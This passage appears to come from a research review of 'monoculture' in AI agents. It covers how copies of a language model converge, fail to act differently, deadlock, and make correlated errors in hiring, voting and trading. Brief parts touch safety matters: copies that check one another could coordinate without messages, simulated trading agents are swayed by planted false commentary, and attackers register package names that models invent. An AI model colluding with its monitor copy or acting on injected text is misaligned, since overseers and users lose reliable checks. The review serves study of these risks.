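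Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. The term is rather strong for the evidence, because a conversation that stays near its first subject isn't necessarily becoming narrower. The Vendi Score measures narrowing more directly, by estimating how many different meanings a stretch of text contains. Scaled by the amount of text, it fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations (interval 0.003 to 0.038). In the comparison with Reddit, the human discussions scored 0.313 higher than the models. The models' conversations therefore seem to have been narrow from early on and narrowed only a little further. Unlike the agents, people on Reddit could also bring in news and their own experience.

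None of the thirteen interventions Kong and colleagues tried reliably broadened the conversations. These included changing personas and prompts, removing the agents' memory, mixing models from different developers, and inserting random disturbances every 30 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold but cut the distance its conversations travelled from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each degenerated into different nonsense. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so moderate improvements could have gone unnoticed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompts broaden the answers to a single request, which is compatible with these results because a prompt may lose its effect over hundreds of rounds.

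Kong and colleagues doubt that conformity fully explains why the conversations converge. When they altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to make it less inclined to go along with others, its tendency to comply fell by 58%, but the conversations converged as before. Conversations also converged with two models that hobbyists had modified to refuse fewer requests, which suggests that safety training isn't required either.

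The strongest evidence comes from a single agent that continued from its own earlier text, with no other agents to conform to. Its writing also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model tends to repeat whatever is already common in its input, and that each repetition makes the next more likely. They found some support for this inside Llama 3 8B, where components that look up earlier sequences and promote their continuation became more active as the conversation went on. They present this mechanism as possible but unproven.

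If they are right, the reaction rule that copies share applies to any text in the input, including the agent's own, and not just to the majority's view. Groups can still end up in different places. In one comparison, all four models came to ask more questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards collectivist language while Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini drifted towards individualist language. Late in the conversations, a classifier could still recognise which model had written the text.

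A researcher could learn more from letting one agent run for hundreds of rounds than from asking it the same question hundreds of times. Kong and colleagues used only the first 50 rounds to predict where each model's conversations would level off. Their predictions were off by 0.060 on average, nearly a third of the typical distance of 0.192.

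## Can copies of a model act apart when they need to?

Copies of a model agree easily, which helps when a task requires the same choice from each of them. Other tasks require different choices. Suppose ten jobs are waiting, and two agents that can't communicate each take one. If both take the same job, one wastes its effort. Each should avoid the job the other will take, but copies with the same input tend to avoid the same jobs and then choose the same one from the rest.

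### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people match each other's choices without communicating. If two people each choose heads or tails and win only if they match, they usually both choose heads. Two people who must meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower. Such options, called focal points, stand out for reasons unrelated to the rewards, and each person can expect the other to notice them.

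Focal points can help players coordinate much more often than they would by chance. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win if the numbers match. Players who choose at random win 1% of the time. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, and two players who picked at random from just these three would win a third of the time.

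The same cue doesn't help players who need to choose differently. If heads stands out to both of them and both follow a rule to choose the less obvious side, they both choose tails. They need something that distinguishes them, such as an agreement that the player whose name comes first alphabetically takes heads.

Ballestero and colleagues apply this research to language models. They study both primary and strategic monoculture. Primary monoculture is the similarity of models that have no incentive to match or differ. Strategic monoculture is agreement that models raise or lower in response to an incentive, for instance by predicting what will come to the other player's mind or by looking for a focal point.

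### What random choice guarantees

Ballestero and colleagues analyse two games in which two players each choose one of the same n options without communicating. The players win the coordination game if they choose the same option, and the divergence game if they choose different ones.

A player who chooses uniformly at random among n options will match the other player with probability 1/n, whatever the other player does. This guarantees a 1/n chance of winning the coordination game and an (n − 1)/n chance of winning the divergence game. No strategy can guarantee more, because every strategy has exactly these chances against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random.

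With ten options, random choice wins the coordination game 10% of the time and the divergence game 90% of the time. Now suppose both players choose the same favourite 80% of the time and spread the other 20% evenly over the remaining nine options. They match with probability

0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² = 0.64

The shared favourite raises the copies' chance of winning the coordination game from 10% to 64% but lowers their chance of winning the divergence game from 90% to 36%. If they always chose the favourite, they would always coordinate and never diverge.

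One player who chooses uniformly at random is enough to restore the 90%, even if the other keeps choosing its favourite. Copies with the same instructions can't rely on this, because they usually follow the same strategy, so if one fails to randomise, the other probably will too.

### Rewards for matching and for differing

To see how models play these games, Ballestero and colleagues also gave their 16 models the 12 open questions with two other instructions, bringing the total to 28,800 answers. In both, they told the model that another language model was answering the same question. In one, they promised a reward for matching that model's answer, and in the other, for giving a different answer.

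They also gave the questions to 301 people in the United States, each with one of the three instructions. People could earn an extra dollar, whereas the models' reward existed only in the prompt. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
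| Differ from the other player | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models responded to incentives to match or to differ. But copies of a model that were trying to differ still matched 27% of the time, nearly twice as often as people who weren't trying to do either.

Pairs of people are in some ways more fairly compared with pairs of different models than with pairs of copies, because two people are different individuals. The instruction to differ cut the match rate by about three-quarters for people and for different models, but by only about half for copies. By this measure, different models respond to the incentive about as well as people do, but they start from a higher match rate.

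Results varied widely around these averages. Gemma 3 27B seemed unaffected by the incentives, as its copies matched 92% of the time without a reward, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ. Without this model, the average match rate for copies trying to differ would be 23%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, at 11% and 12%. Reasoning models were generally better than others at differing, but not at matching. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

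Some changes in the models' answers show that they didn't just give the first answer that came up. The number 1 made up 6% of the models' numbers when they had no incentive, but 79% when they were trying to match. The letter "e", the most common letter in English, rose from 8% to 50%. However, "A" made up another 46%. Matching is still hard when there are two focal points, and two letters drawn at random from all the models' answers would match less than half of the time.

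Models don't always beat people at matching. Aharon and colleagues used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better than the models when trying to match. More reasoning didn't help the models, and GPT-oss-120B often argued at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Choosing the first option helps agents match only if they see the same order. The models did as well as people or better when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

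Their main comparison pooled models from several families, and models from the same family matched more often. But pooling can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Ballestero and colleagues, whose pairs of different models also beat people. The choice of questions seems to matter too.

Tacit coordination also matters when one copy of a model is meant to check another, because the two can settle on the same choice without exchanging a message.

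### Why the right strategy still leads to collisions

Most models wrote out some reasoning before they answered. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the strategy in that reasoning. When models were trying to match, they mostly reasoned about what the other player would find obvious or which option was a focal point. When they were trying to differ, they mostly reasoned about choosing something obscure, or something less predictable than the usual obscure answers.

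Copies of a model tend to find the same answers obscure, so choosing something obscure, though a sensible way to avoid matching a stranger, may not stop them from matching each other. When the models were trying to differ, they chose "q" for 33% of their letters and teal for 27% of their colours. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 17% of their cities, whereas the most common city among people, Oslo, made up only 3%. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, with no reward for being different, the answers were also concentrated, mostly on durian and rambutan.

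Thinking one step further doesn't solve the problem. An agent that expects its copy to choose "q" might switch to "z", but the copy can make the same prediction and switch to "z" too. The agents will still collide if they think the same number of steps ahead and have the same idea of what comes next.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from about 53,000 plays of various games. Shared reasoning helped copies when both gained from the same action, but when they needed to act differently, knowing their partner was a copy gave them no way to decide who should do what. The advantage in coordination games also became a disadvantage when the games involved teams instead of two players.

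Two agents can follow the same rule to randomise exactly and still make different choices, but randomising wasn't among the most common strategies in the models' reasoning.

Giving a wide range of answers doesn't reliably keep copies from matching either. In 50 attempts to differ from its copies, OpenAI's o4-mini gave about 24 different answers to the average question, yet the copies matched 14% of the time. If it had chosen evenly among 24 answers, they would have matched 4% of the time.

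### Ways to make copies differ

To test whether the models knew too few answers, Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one from its list uniformly at random. The models produced the lists easily. Two copies that both used this method matched 12% of the time, down from the original 27%, but perfectly random choices would have matched only about 2% of the time (8% for months, because there are only twelve). Copies therefore still favoured some of the same items when told to choose at random.

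When only one copy used a list and the other answered the original request to differ, they matched 4% of the time. This fits the theory that one random player is enough. Giving the copies different instructions also made them less alike. An owner who controls both agents could let software make the random choice.

In the ten models that allowed a fair test, the lowest temperature made copies match more often under all three instructions. The highest temperature made them match less often, which helped them differ but made it harder for them to match when they were trying to, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance. Even at the highest temperature, people were better at differing than copies were.

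Telling the models that the other player was using an identical copy of them had little effect on average. The match rate rose by 1.7 percentage points when they were trying to match and fell by 2 points when they were trying to differ, but neither change was statistically significant. Models without reasoning, however, got significantly better at differing. Randomising also became more common in the models' written reasoning. Telling the models that they faced a person made no clear difference.

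Ballestero and colleagues also gave the agents personas based on the age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education of 50 people from the study. The agents' answers moved closer to those of people, but copies were still much worse than people at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier. These demographic profiles did not specify which answer to choose. Personas that assigned each agent a different region of the world would probably work better for choosing cities.

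Of these changes, pairing different models had one of the largest effects, lowering the match rate from 27% to 9% when the models were trying to differ. But it also lowered the match rate from 72% to 53% when they were trying to match, so an owner who needs agents to do both tasks has a reason to keep copies and give them explicit roles.

### Learners that start out identical

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues argue in *The Symmetry Trap*, a paper listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that identical agents can fail to learn from experience that they should take different roles. Their theory covers gradient-based learning, which changes a strategy in small steps in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

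A game with two options shows how this can happen. Suppose one agent chooses A with probability p and the other with probability q, and both win if they choose differently. Their chance of winning is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

This chance changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p rises and 1 − 2p as q rises. If p and q start out equal, the two rates are equal too, so every learning step changes both agents in the same way. Two agents that start at 0.8 both move to 0.5 and stop there, winning half of the time. They would win every time if one always chose A and the other always chose B, but learners that stay identical cannot reach that outcome.

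In this example, a small difference between the agents is enough to get them out of the trap. If one starts with a 0.80 probability of choosing A and the other with 0.79, and each step is a tenth of the rate of change, the gap between them grows by 20% per step. After 25 steps, one chooses A about 98% of the time and the other about 2%. The point where both choose A half the time is therefore a saddle point. Identical agents converge to it, but agents that differ even slightly move away from it.

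Karuturi and colleagues prove that identically initialised agents converge on such a point in symmetric games that reward agents for acting differently. They also derive a threshold below which the differences between agents are too small for them to escape. In the simple example, any difference is eventually enough, so a threshold requires another condition, such as limited training time or a force that pulls the agents back together.

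The agents must also remain identical during learning, which is a stronger assumption than starting out identical. Real learners usually estimate how to adjust their choices from individual plays. If one agent happens to choose A and the other B, and they win, each learns to favour the option it chose. Separate learners can therefore become different by chance.

Learners that share one set of weights can't escape in this way, because whatever they learn, two that receive the same input still have the same probability of taking each action. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes such sharing as standard practice when training identical agents to cooperate.

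### Agents whose weights don't change

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent is working, so the proof about gradient learning doesn't apply to most agents on a forum or in an office. Fixed copies are worse off in one respect, because in the example they stay at 0.8 and differ only 32% of the time, while learning moves the agents to 0.5, where they differ half of the time.

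But fixed copies can receive different inputs. Suppose two copies play repeatedly, remember the results, and win when they choose different options. The first time they do so by chance, one has a record of winning with A and the other with B. If both then follow the rule "repeat whatever won", they stay apart. If each copy independently picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one such win in ten rounds is 98%. Sharing a reaction rule becomes an advantage once the copies' histories differ.

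Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way. Karuturi and colleagues report significant losses from monoculture in experiments that included language models playing Hawk-Dove, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly. This suggests that memory of earlier rounds doesn't reliably solve the problem. But the losses may not have the cause given in the proof, since they would also occur if the models failed to take different roles for some other reason.

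*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested fixed models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they are in deadlock, and nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

When all agents acted at the same time and couldn't communicate, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of random play, but Gemini's is clearly worse.

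Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini.

| Change | Runs with deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Rule that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

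Under the even-odd rule, agents with the same model and the same instructions can act differently because each applies the rule to its own number. One round of messages probably fails because all the agents announce their plans at the same time and cannot adjust them afterward. Letting the agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

It is harder to explain why telling agents to think about the others worked. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that tried to predict which of several equally attractive targets a copy would choose were as uncertain about the copy's choice as about their own. The method that worked assigned jobs according to the current situation. One guess is that thinking about the others made Gemini's agents wait at different times.

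*DPBench* compares groups of copies only with other groups of copies, so it doesn't show how much less often a group of different models would deadlock. Deadlock is also an imperfect measure of how alike agents are, because it became rarer with ten agents even though they were just as alike.

Extra training doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Qwen3-14B reached deadlock in 87% to 90% of runs before and after additional reinforcement learning. This may be partly because a group could earn a high reward without anyone eating.

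Agents that have no numbers or fixed positions to tell them apart need randomness to act differently. If two agents following the same deterministic rule collide, both may switch and collide again. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents in a ring try to choose colours different from their neighbours'. The benchmark leaves out simple deterministic methods because they provably fail when all positions are alike.

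Patil and colleagues describe a method that needs only one round of messages. Each agent draws a random number and sends it to the others, and the ranking of the numbers determines who does what. In a game with two agents and two actions, their trained agents took different actions every time, while deterministic methods did so only about half the time. Private random choices could succeed at most half the time in this game, so the improvement comes from sharing the numbers.

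Copies of a language model that compare numbers to decide which goes first should get those numbers from software instead of making them up. When models could name any positive number in an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, 37% of their answers were 7. Two copies that both announced 7 would still not know which should go first.

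## What goes wrong when many decisions come from one model?

Collisions between copies are easy to notice because two agents end up doing the same job. Sharing a model can also do harm when each user makes a separate decision and the model improves every one. For example, two employers that rank applicants with the same good algorithm may each hire better than they would by ignoring it, yet together hire weaker applicants than if the algorithm had never existed.

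### A better algorithm that lowers the total

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen when two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement, which is noisy but independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which is also noisy but more accurate. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes. The firms then hire in a random order, and candidates accept any offer. The first firm takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

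Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.2 for the algorithm. Each firm then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

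| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each then gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if both relied on their own judgement. The total is highest, at 2.509, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm would then gain by using it too.

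When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average hire improves from 1.429 to 1.478 for the firm that hires first and falls from 1.054 to 1.000 for the firm that hires second. About half of that fall comes from facing a more accurate competitor, which takes the best candidate more often. The rest comes from sharing a ranking. If the algorithm wrongly puts the second-best candidate on top, it ranks the best candidate above the worst only 69% of the time, because a ranking with one mistake is more likely to contain another. The second firm would rank that pair correctly 76% of the time using its own judgement.

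The theorem requires two conditions. The second firm must be better off when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. And when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than its second choice. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use even though it lowers the total value of their hires. The Mallows model always meets both conditions.

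The range of algorithms that firms would both adopt and lose by may be narrow. In the example, it runs only from a φ of about 2.14 to about 2.22, and the loss is small, at about 0.2%. At a φ of 2.5, sharing the algorithm gives a total of 2.54, compared with 2.48 for separate judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm with three. They can construct worse cases by including candidates who cost a firm more than they produce, which can turn a positive total negative.

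Other models of noise give different results. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking or use equally accurate independent ones. With 15 candidates and one kind of noise, sharing is better. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that testing an algorithm at one firm can't show what happens when every firm uses it.

### When every employer rejects the same person

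Applicants have a different worry, which is that one algorithm's low opinion of them will follow them everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, meaning the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it as

homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere / product of the separate failure rates

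Suppose two lenders each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 9% of applicants would be rejected by both. Homogenization is the actual share rejected by both, divided by this 9%. If the actual share is 18%, homogenization is 2. If the lenders use the same algorithm and the same cut-off, they reject the same 30%, and homogenization is 3.3.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise this number by training sets of simple models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. The models in a set learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of equal size. Sharing the records usually increased homogenization but hardly changed the models' error rates, so comparing error rates would not have revealed the difference. The effect was larger for individuals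 than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could overlook people whom every model fails.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers that started from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, were less homogeneous than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from all learning the quirks of one small dataset. The method of adapting the pretrained model also affected homogeneity.

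*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from real hiring. It uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company's models, which are much simpler than language models, compare how an applicant plays with how a client's current employees play, and recommend the applicant or not.

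Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and ten independent decisions at that rate would leave only about 0.02% of applicants without a recommendation. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rate.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from using one vendor. Applicants who suit few jobs will often be rejected even if every employer has its own method, just as models with nothing in common will fail together on hard questions. The researchers tried to address this using data from an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies. In that data, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the experiment's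 designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences between applicants that could produce repeated rejection. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so its models shared input data as well as a vendor.

Few of these applicants would have been rejected everywhere. In a simulation that ran 939 of them through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Applicants who applied only to positions plausibly related to their real applications needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

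*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that exclusion is a poor objection to monoculture. (Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring theorem.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When one firm hires the top candidate in a shared ranking, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With separate algorithms, someone every firm ranks second can still be left without a job if each firm hires a different favourite.

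They accept that a shared algorithm changes who misses out. They also accept that sharing one would be worse for a disadvantaged group if each available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, because a single algorithm would then exclude one group entirely, while a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

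The argument is strong when the number of places is fixed. It is weaker when accepting one person doesn't use up a place, as with many loans, or when the decision is only about who gets an interview. In Kim and colleagues' screening simulation, the number of people who got no interview depended heavily on whether the firms shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview has little value to someone who doesn't get the job. Applicants might disagree, but counting the people screened out overstates how many lose a job because of monoculture.

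### Second opinions from the same model

Organisations often ask several agents the same question and go with the majority. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the three agents always give the same answer, their majority vote is right 80% of the time, and the two extra agents the owner paid for do not improve accuracy.

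Agreement among identical agents is also misleading. If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. When three identical agents agree, they are right 80% of the time. The owner sees three matching answers in both cases. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a failure common to all the agents looks like corroboration, and recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules.

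Most groups of agents are somewhere between independent and identical. A common way to describe them is the effective number, the number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable as the group's. If n agents have errors with the same variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent agents would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

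m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With ten agents and r = 0.68, the effective number is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more agents barely raises it, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.47 here.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten language-model forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones, a result that Wang and Saxena (2026) cite in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer is correct, and the price serves as the group's estimate. In the study's main market, ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B took turns trading for three rounds and could see the current price.

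The agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rather than forecasting events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. When the researchers ran four model families separately, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets with 5 to 40 agents did about equally well.

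These correlations include the effect of question difficulty. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, difficulty alone made the models' errors correlate at 0.56, so ten of those models would count as 1.65 independent models. A low effective number is good evidence that asking the same model again won't help, but it doesn't show that a different model would do better.

Using different models helped somewhat in this study. Errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten agents at that level would count as about 2.2 independent agents. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

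The effective number also rises when agents become more erratic. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 increased the effective number of ten agents from 1.2 to 3.4, but cut each agent's accuracy from 71% to 62%. Averaging over more agents can cancel the extra randomness, leaving mostly the answer the model already favoured.

Begin and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to preference tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the correlation rose from 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after preference tuning. For the 70-billion version, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, but accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. An owner who chose the supervised fine-tuned 70-billion version for its more independent errors would therefore lose ten points of accuracy per agent.

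### Traders that read the same news

In a market, agents that make the same mistake can also change the conditions they all face. If they all sell, the price falls, and each of them then sees the lower price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models as traders.

They first measured how similarly the models traded. Seven models each responded five times to each of 64 market situations, which differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The researchers averaged the five responses. Buying an underpriced asset pushes its price towards the true value, so they fitted a line predicting each model's trades from the gap and kept only the part of each trade that the line didn't explain. They then calculated the correlation between these remainders for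 each of the 21 pairs of models.

More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders, whether capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a general exam, or with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between two models' answers. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging over more models reduced the variance of the remainder only to 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model. By the effective-number formula, an unlimited number of such models would count as about two.

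The finding about providers is weaker than it sounds, because three pairs of models from the same company are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three such pairs. The 21 pairs also aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is probably less certain than the reported statistics imply.

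The remainder is not necessarily error either, because it includes responses to analysts' opinions and recent price movements, and two good traders might respond to these in the same sensible way. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the effect of such behaviour depends on the circumstances.

Their market simulations illustrate both possibilities. Each ran for 100 rounds and had one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. The copies received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the price moved in proportion to the average net order.

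When the estimate was reliable, replacing random traders with copies of any of three models kept the price closer to the true value, and adding more copies brought it closer still. Agreement helped here because the copies all bought when the asset was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, corrected the price least because it placed smaller orders than Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

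The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that ignores the commentary buys, while one that believes it values the asset at between 92 and 96 and sells. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

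| Model | Orders in the right direction, mixed commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Shared models may not be the main cause of this failure. Every agent received the same false claims, and all three models tended to believe them, so a market mixing the three would probably have gone wrong too. The researchers didn't test mixed markets, or markets where agents read different commentary. Those tests could separate the effect of a common prior from the effect of a common input.

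The simulation also leaves out much of what could make a real market more or less stable. It has one asset, whose true value doesn't respond to trading, and no trader learns from being wrong or profits by betting against the copies. Each condition had only three to five runs. Ross and colleagues say real markets could amplify or dampen the effects.

Wang and Saxena ran a different simulation, using decisions they had measured from three newer models. All three models sold their entire position after one fake headline. With 400 agents making such decisions, the headline crashed the simulated market in every run, because the orders arrived at nearly the same time. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased a drop from 9.2%, about the size of the American "flash crash" of 2010, to 17.3%.

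Making the agents more diverse can prevent this, but two controls outside the model also removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that doesn't wait for the model's decision, and fixed limits on losses. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading designs, seven of which had released code, and found neither control in that code. Of the 15 designs, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family and 14 read news, so a single false story could reach most of them.

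### Package names that don't exist

Attackers can profit from a mistake that many models repeat. Programmers build software from packages, reusable code that anyone can download from public registries. Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register malicious code under the invented name and infect anyone who follows the recommendation, an attack called slopsquatting.

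Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the code. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all four companies' models, though the registries' rules block some names.

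An earlier version of the study counted 127 shared names, but 26 of those came from correct code that imported real packages whose import name differs from their package name. Some of the remaining overlap may come from the prompts, since all five models answered the same ones and a prompt can hint at a name.

Attackers haven't rushed to use these names. Six months later, only about 1% of the invented names had been registered. Names on a list that had accidentally become public were registered no faster than the others. Still, one invented name became a malicious package after the experiment, and at least 23 names that the models suggest had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

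How often models invent packages depends on the request. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when models worked on 189 realistic programming tasks, so its researchers had to add prompts about obscure or made-up libraries to get enough examples. In Churilov's data, the rate was about twice as high for prompts written by a language model as for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

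An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist will get an error and can look for another. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no such error. Asking a second model to confirm the name is unlikely to help if the name is one of the 104.

### When sharing a model is the better choice

Replacing copies with different models can make a group worse if the other models are less accurate. Suppose an owner has one agent that is right 90% of the time and adds two from other developers that are each right 70% of the time, with all errors independent. The majority of the three is right only 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the first agent alone. If the other two were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time. The two added agents must each be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to beat the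 first agent, and that threshold would be higher if the three agents' errors were correlated.

Other studies found similar trade-offs. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms hired best when they used recent models, which were more alike but also more accurate. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, when a task rewarded matching, copies of the same model matched each other more often than different models did.

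Hedden and Raghavan also point out that firms can share one algorithm and still draw on several. They think the best argument against monoculture is that it loses information that a variety of algorithms would provide, but a vendor could combine many algorithms into one ensemble and let every firm use it. They show that such an ensemble can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, because every decision uses information from all of them. They aren't sure this is practical, because competing developers would have to contribute their algorithms, and those algorithms would still need to make different mistakes.

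Some researchers argue that a shared algorithm may be easier to inspect for discrimination because its ranking directly determines who gets hired. When firms use different algorithms, the result also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

The pymetrics records partly support this. American regulators look for cases where one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. When all positions were combined, no racial group's rate fell below that threshold. When the researchers examined each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell below it in about 11% of the positions with enough data, by a statistically significant margin. Because the positions shared one vendor, the researchers could check hundreds of them at once, but the vendor's published analysis had used the combined figures, which did not show the problem.
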